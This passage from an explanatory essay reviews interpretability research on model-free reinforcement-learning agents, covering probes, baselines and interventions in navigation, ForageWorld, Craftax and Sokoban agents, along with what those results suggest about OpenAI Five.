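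The evidence for maps is weaker in agents that could see through a depth camera. Floor plans decoded from the trained network's memory overlapped with the true ones by 40.1%, slightly less than the 42.9% for an untrained network. On a measure that gave equal weight to free and blocked space, the trained network scored higher, at 61.8% to 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the problem has no easier solution. OpenAI Five, with its 16,000 inputs, was more like the agents that could see. If it built anything like a map, the map most likely covered what it had to infer, such as the positions of enemy heroes out of sight. The baseline for a probe of those positions would be the last place the agent saw each hero.

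### Foragers that needed a position lesson

A probe can also find something that the researchers put there. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained PPO agents with recurrent networks to survive in ForageWorld, a game on a 96-by-96 grid. An agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to sleep, find cows and lakes, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

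The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred to return to places where they had seen more cows and fewer predators. Linear decoders could also use an agent's hidden state to predict its position relative to its starting point, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. A single decoder worked across many different arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that model-free agents can develop memory and planning without an explicit world model.

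However, these agents had an additional output that the researchers trained to predict the agent's current position, using the correct answers. This training also shaped the hidden state that the decoders later read. When the researchers removed it, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to the network's "inability to encode position information using the PPO objective alone".

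This is evidence against the idea that training on reward produces every representation that would help an agent earn more reward. Knowing its position would have helped the agent in large arenas, but it didn't learn to represent its position without being directly taught to. The contrast with the blind navigators is smaller than it seems, because those agents received their position as an input and only had to work out the layout of the house.

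Predicting future positions isn't strong evidence of planning either. An agent near the edge of the arena can only stay there or move inwards, and these agents often returned to their starting point. A decoder with access to the present position can use these tendencies to improve its forecasts. The blind agents' decoders beat chance at predicting positions 10 steps ahead but not at much longer ranges. Wijmans and colleagues explain the long-range failure by noting that the agent often had to turn back and could not have predicted this.

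### An agent with no sign of explicit goals

In the clearest negative case, probes did no better than their baselines. The agent was a 5-million-parameter transformer trained with PPO for a billion steps on Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter. Like OpenAI Five, it received game quantities instead of pixels. Researchers trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and which visible square it would interact with.

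The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, since an agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. The researchers also tried to steer the agent towards other goals by adding the directions they had found to its activations, but it didn't pursue those goals. Without the baseline and the intervention, the probes' accuracy would have looked like evidence that the agent represented its goals.

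Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researchers retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. When they transferred the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

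They interpret these weights as controlling reflexes tied to particular goals, not a general planner that could pursue any goal. The result also shows the limits of a failed probe, because the agent had something that a small change could redirect, even though it was not a goal encoded linearly in the activations. However, the transferred weights came from new training, so they may have added some of the behaviour rather than revealed it.

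### When does a network have a world model?

Li and colleagues turn these controls into a definition of a world model. In their example, the world is a living room, and a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns camera images of it into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. The floor plan must also be a simple or humanly understandable description of the room, since otherwise almost anything would count as a world model.

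They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. Their condition for a "learned" model is the raw-observation baseline in mathematical form. A model is "emergent" only if no simple function of the output produces it. It is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. Their example of a causal model comes from a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value.

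The condition on outputs is a problem for several of the OpenAI Five decoders. The network outputs an estimate of its future reward, and winning, kills and towers all earn reward. The chance of winning is probably close to a simple function of that estimate, so finding it in the hidden state is unsurprising. The network could hardly produce the estimate without that information. Predictions of where a hero will go are more interesting by this standard, because a reward estimate doesn't specify a location.

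Under Li and colleagues' definition, a world model can be approximate and can exist alongside crude heuristics. They also describe "local" world models, which work only in some situations. An agent could have a local model of last hits on creeps and rely on shortcuts in team fights, and this would fit the 2019 hypothesis of "some" abstraction quite well.

### Is intervention evidence circular?

Richens and colleagues object to treating intervention experiments as proof of a world model. In these experiments, researchers change an internal representation and check whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this assumes the agent acts competently when the world changes. By the earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, only an agent with a causal world model can do that, so the proof would assume its own conclusion.

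This seems too strong as a general objection. Researchers who intervene can test whether the agent responds consistently instead of assuming that it will. They predicted a consistent response from the Craftax agent and were wrong, which could not have happened if the experiment had assumed its conclusion.

Consistent behaviour after an intervention also doesn't require a causal model of the world. An agent could calculate damage minus health and attack whenever the result is at least zero. If its next hit does 40 damage and the enemy has 45 health, the result is −5 and it doesn't attack. If researchers change the −5 to 5, it attacks, as it would if the enemy had 35 health. The agent responds consistently but has no representation of hits reducing health. The theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of changes to the environment, and a few successful edits to one variable are far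 from showing that.

The experiment would still show that the agent's decision depends on a variable that compares damage with health, which is most of what a learned abstraction requires. It would not show that the agent has a transition model, and Richens and colleagues' warning is justified on that point.

Circularity becomes a real danger when researchers decide what a variable means by looking at the effect of changing it. Suppose they find a direction in OpenAI Five's activations that makes a hero attack, and they label it "this hit kills". They can't then cite the attack as evidence that the hero acted on a belief about killing, because the direction might simply mean "attack". Both meanings predict an attack on a nearby enemy, but they differ elsewhere:

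| Situation | If the direction means "this hit kills" | If it means "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy is within reach | The hero attacks | The hero attacks |
| The enemy is slightly out of reach | The hero moves closer | The hero attacks something else within reach |
| A powerful spell is also ready | The hero saves the spell | The hero's use of the spell doesn't change |

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers can first use a probe on held-out games to decide what a direction in the activations represents, then test predictions that follow from that meaning alone. They should also try changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change in any direction may disrupt the network. They should decide in advance how strongly to change the activations, because someone who tries enough layers and strengths will eventually find a combination that produces the expected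 behaviour.

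## The Sokoban agent whose planning was traced to its weights

Tracing a representation back to the weights that compute it is a good protection against circular reasoning. Researchers have done this for part of a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found the agent's plans in its memory, changed them, and then found the weights that build them. Those weights contain the game's rule that pushing a box moves it one square in the direction of the push. This is the most complete account so far of a game mechanic inside a model-free agent.

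### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and must push every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10 by 10 squares, with four boxes and walls around the edge. The whole board is visible, and nothing moves unless the player moves it.

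*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's network, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is a stack of maps, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board, rather than the plain list of numbers in an ordinary LSTM. To update a square, the network combines the old numbers in the 3-by-3 patch around it, using a set of weights called a kernel. Like any convolutional network, the DRC applies the same kernels to every square.

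The most-studied version has three layers of 32 channels each. It runs through all three layers three times before every move, making nine successive updates. It has 1.29 million parameters, less than 1% as many as OpenAI Five. Its designers gave it no component for predicting the next position and no search procedure, and they trained it on reward alone.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An agent built with a learned model of the game solved 84%.

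### Better play after a pause

Guez and colleagues reasoned that an agent that plans should play better if it has more time to think. They held the agent still at the start of a level, giving its memory extra updates before the first move, and it solved considerably more levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) mention the same gain from showing the network the first position ten times. But their detailed results, like the 2024 paper, attribute the gain to six steps, which raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones.

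The agent also gives itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle before a push it can't undo, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they could read from its memory changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained an agent with a slightly smaller penalty for the "do nothing" action, it spent more of this time standing still, but the total time it spent pacing or waiting stayed the same.

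These results are consistent with planning, but they don't prove that the agent plans. Information spreads through the DRC's memory mostly from square to square, so a network that doesn't plan might also choose better moves once it has received information from the far side of the board.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan directly. They guessed that the agent would represent, for every square, which side the agent will next enter it from and which direction a box will next leave it in. Each of these has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers took them from the rest of each game.

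Each linear probe had only 160 parameters and answered a question about a square using the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The baseline probes used the raw observation instead. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five answers, so that the common answer "never" doesn't dominate. The scores for the agent's memory come from its second layer.

| What the probe receives | Side from which the agent enters | Direction in which a box leaves |
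|---|---|---|
| Observation of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation of the 3-by-3 patch around it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory of the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory of the 3-by-3 patch around it | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The first baseline is weak because a single square of the board gives almost no information about where a box will go. The comparison between rows is more informative. Adding the neighbouring squares greatly improves a probe of the observation but hardly improves a probe of the memory. The agent has already gathered what it needs from the rest of the board and stored the result at the relevant square.

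The observation shows the whole Sokoban level, so a powerful enough program could work out all of this from it. But a linear probe with 160 parameters can't solve Sokoban levels, so the agent must have done most of that work.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer of memory. These probes had 64 times as many parameters but beat their baseline only slightly. The plan is apparently a map of arrows that the agent follows from wherever it is.

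### Plans that grow from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew these arrows after each update, they saw paths growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the paths met. Several paths often grew at once. Some early plans sent two boxes to the same target, or sent a box down a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind it to push. The arrows usually changed to show a workable route within a few updates.

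The researchers chose these examples from levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see, so they also ran a quantitative test. They built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If plans grow square by square, information from the far end should take longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any thinking steps, but it needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors.

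On the same board, the agent made the fatal push when it had no time to think and avoided it when it did. This is hard to explain if the agent only stored responses to familiar positions.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the agent's memory, marking the squares of the short route as "never" and placing an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried changes of similar size in random directions.

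| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between directions. Disturbing the memory along the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The gap between the rows is therefore the evidence that the arrows mean what the probes suggest.

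In another 200 blocked-corridor levels, the agent always failed without thinking steps. An arrow in the right place, such as one leading into the corridor, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Damage to the network could easily cause a detour, but it is unlikely to explain this improvement because it seldom makes an agent better at a puzzle.

### Path channels

A probe combines all the numbers it receives, so it doesn't show where in the network the plan is. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the DRC's 96 channels one by one and found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The longer-range channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different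 directions at different times.

The researchers classified 59 of the channels as path channels, of which 20 are for boxes, 10 are for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include 8 that mark where things are, 8 that hold the next action, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they carry from one step to the next should greatly reduce the agent's performance. At each step, the researchers set the old values of chosen channels to zero but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the number of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

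They also rewrote the channels to make the agent choose a different move, and counted how often it did so:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent plan, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

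The two highest scores are the least interesting because those channels come just before the output, so changing them is close to choosing a different move directly. The box channels describe where boxes will go, and changing them usually changed the agent's move to match. The agent channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent is walking without pushing a box, and the test also included pushes.

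Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they had also learned to use channels that merely accompany the plan.

### A path through five squares

The kernels that connect the path channels encode the rule for pushing boxes. When a box-right channel is active on one square, some of these kernels activate it on the next square to the right, because the push would move the box there. Others do the same for up, down and left.

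A corridor of five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, shows how this produces a plan. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The box keeps the box-right channel at 1 on square 1. The target adds −1 to the channel on square 5, because a box should stay on a target once it gets there. At every update, each square also receives 0.8 times the previous value of the square to its left.

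| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | −0.59 |

After three updates, squares 1 to 4 are positive, and pushing the box right from each in turn takes it to the target. The fourth update adds 0.41 to square 5, which is too little to cancel the −1 there, so the plan ends at the target.

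The real network can finish sooner because it also has mirror-image kernels that pass values from right to left. These extend a second path backwards from square 4, the last square the box has to move from. With both kinds of kernel, squares 2 and 3 would fill at the first update, completing the path.

Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from, say, the box-right channel to the box-down channel. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path normally goes straight while it can. The network also converts box plans into plans for the agent. One kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel but shifts it up one square, to where the agent must stand to push the box down.

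Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path kernels as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a box's position. The proofs about competent agents don't show whether an agent uses the transitions that can be inferred from its choices, but this agent's plans depend on them. The pattern is clearest in averages over many kernels. Some individual kernels match it, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two.

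### Dead ends and competing routes

Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the same kernels that extend a path also spread these values. If the corridor had a wall on square 4, the wall's negative value would spread to square 3 and then to square 2, so the path would disappear starting from its far end, and another route could replace it. This works like backtracking, in which a search program returns from a dead end to the last junction.

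To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at a wall positive in a level where the agent normally backtracked. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative values. Making those values positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

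One of these functions is to choose between conflicting routes. When two routes from a box are possible, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. After the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

The network usually picks the shorter route because a shorter path connects sooner, and it has no separate measure of length. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route in a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They wrote both routes into the agent's memory with two squares missing from each. The two paths reached the target together, the longer one arrived with a stronger value, and the agent took it. Choosing the route that connects first is a shortcut in the sense used here, since it works only as long as all routes start growing at the same time. The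 agent combines this shortcut for choosing between plans with an abstraction of how boxes move.

The researchers disagree about whether to call this process search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search from both ends that evaluates plans as it goes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scored several complete plans and picked the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The 2025 analysis falls between these views, because the strength of a path serves as a rough score. The more important point for the question of mechanics is that the same push rule builds every route, chosen or not.

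### Levels unlike those in training

If the agent has a general rule for how boxes move, it should plan in levels that its training could not have produced. Bush and colleagues tested four kinds of such levels. The agent formed sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes instead of four. It also planned routes for boxes in levels with no player to push them, though in some of these the plan later faded. When a wall appeared on a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show. When a wall vanished and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples.

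In the other two, the agent kept to its old route. The researchers suggest that it may treat some plans as finished. It had only ever needed a static map of the walls, so training would not have rewarded it for checking again. The examples do not establish a success rate, but they do show zero-shot transfer, which a table of stored positions would not have produced.

The DRC's output layer only accepts 10-by-10 boards, so to test the agent on larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer in 2024 with a small probe that read the next action from the network's memory. The agent then solved some much larger levels, including one of 13 by 17 squares. It could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares, and a level with a long dead end at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

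This happens because paths in the path channels faded out after 10 to 15 squares on a 40-by-40 board. Training had made the kernel weights just strong enough for the distances on a small board. In the corridor example, where each square passes on 80% of its value, the value would fall to about 0.001 after 30 squares.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied all the weights that update the network's memory by a constant, without further training. The agent then solved the dead-end level at 40 by 40 and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Their main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but their detailed account reports success with 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the memory became chaotic. Scaling only the path kernels worked less well.

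The useful range can be narrow, as the invented numbers show. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 29% of the signal after 30 squares. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.4 gives 1.12, which makes the signal grow thirtyfold over the same distance, and it could easily overwhelm the negative values that stop a path at a wall.

The agent had a rule that applied to boards sixteen times the size of any it had trained on, but it needed help to use the rule fully. Someone who knew only its results on large boards might have concluded that it had memorised small ones.

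### What convolution contributes

Part of the rule's generality comes from the DRC's design, which is the main reason for caution. A network with separate weights for every square would have to learn what a push to the right does separately for each of the 64 squares in the playing area. The DRC learns it once, because convolution applies the same weights at every square. Its memory also has the same layout as the board, and each kernel links neighbouring squares, which suits a game in which boxes move one square at a time. Like the relative positions that helped the Atari agents, this design builds in an assumption that happens to be true of the game.

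The design gave the agent one rule for all squares, but nothing in it links "up" with "left". Although a push works the same way in every direction, the agent learned four similar rules, with separate box channels for each direction (3 for up, 6 for down, 5 for left and 6 for right). These are not perfectly equivalent. In one level with two equally good routes, the agent chose to go down first because the "down" channels reinforced themselves more strongly than the "right" ones.

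Convolution makes the DRC apply the same weights to every square, but the agent had to learn from reward alone which weights move a path in the direction of a push and stop it at a wall. An untrained DRC's weights do neither. The mutual suppression between directions, for instance, was absent for the first 10 million steps and fully formed after 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training.

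### Other networks and another game

The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed the same suppression between competing directions. But the networks all had the same design and were trained on the same game.

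Bush and colleagues applied their probes to a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, with 24 blocks and no memory. The network appeared to improve its plan from layer to layer, though it can't do so from one step to the next. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth layer, and probes for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. Changing the plan in the first layer successfully steered the agent. This kind of planning therefore doesn't require recurrence. But the ResNet is still convolutional, so these results don't show what a network without shared weights would learn.

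The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is much thinner. In this game, an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues found little sign that a DRC trained on this game represented the side from which it would next enter each square. After trying other concepts, they found that probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. Its plans also seemed to change more than in Sokoban, as one would expect with moving ghosts. The researchers ran no interventions, and trying several concepts until one works makes a chance success more likely. They call the results very preliminary and say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

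### What would carry over to OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is much closer to that unanswered case. Its LSTM has no map-shaped memory and doesn't apply one set of weights to every place on the map. Guez and colleagues tested an ordinary LSTM on Sokoban, also with three layers and three passes per move:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
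| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Ordinary LSTM | 5% | 74% |

The ordinary LSTM learned far more slowly and never caught up. It still solved 74% of levels it had not seen, so it must have learned something that generalised. Guez and colleagues measured only its behaviour, so their results don't show whether it had learned a rougher version of the push rule or many local rules. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues warned that an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm from the one they had found.

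The games differ as well. In Sokoban, careful planning is useful because nothing else on the board moves, so a plan for the next 50 moves stays valid, and because one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A Dota 2 player faces five opponents, many of them out of sight, and can recover from most mistakes. A Dota 2 agent therefore gains less from working out long sequences of exact moves. It may gain more from representing mechanics that settle a fight within seconds, such as damage and armour, but the Sokoban studies don't test that.

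The Sokoban agent shows that model-free training can produce an internal rule of a game that the agent uses to choose its actions, which removes one objection to the 2019 hypothesis. It also suggests an inexpensive experiment in which OpenAI would pause a game just before an important decision, feed the same observation to the saved network several times, and then resume play. If OpenAI Five made better decisions after the pause, and the hidden state decoders made better forecasts, its LSTM would probably be doing something similar to the DRC. Worse play would be only weak evidence against this, because OpenAI Five's training never included paused games.
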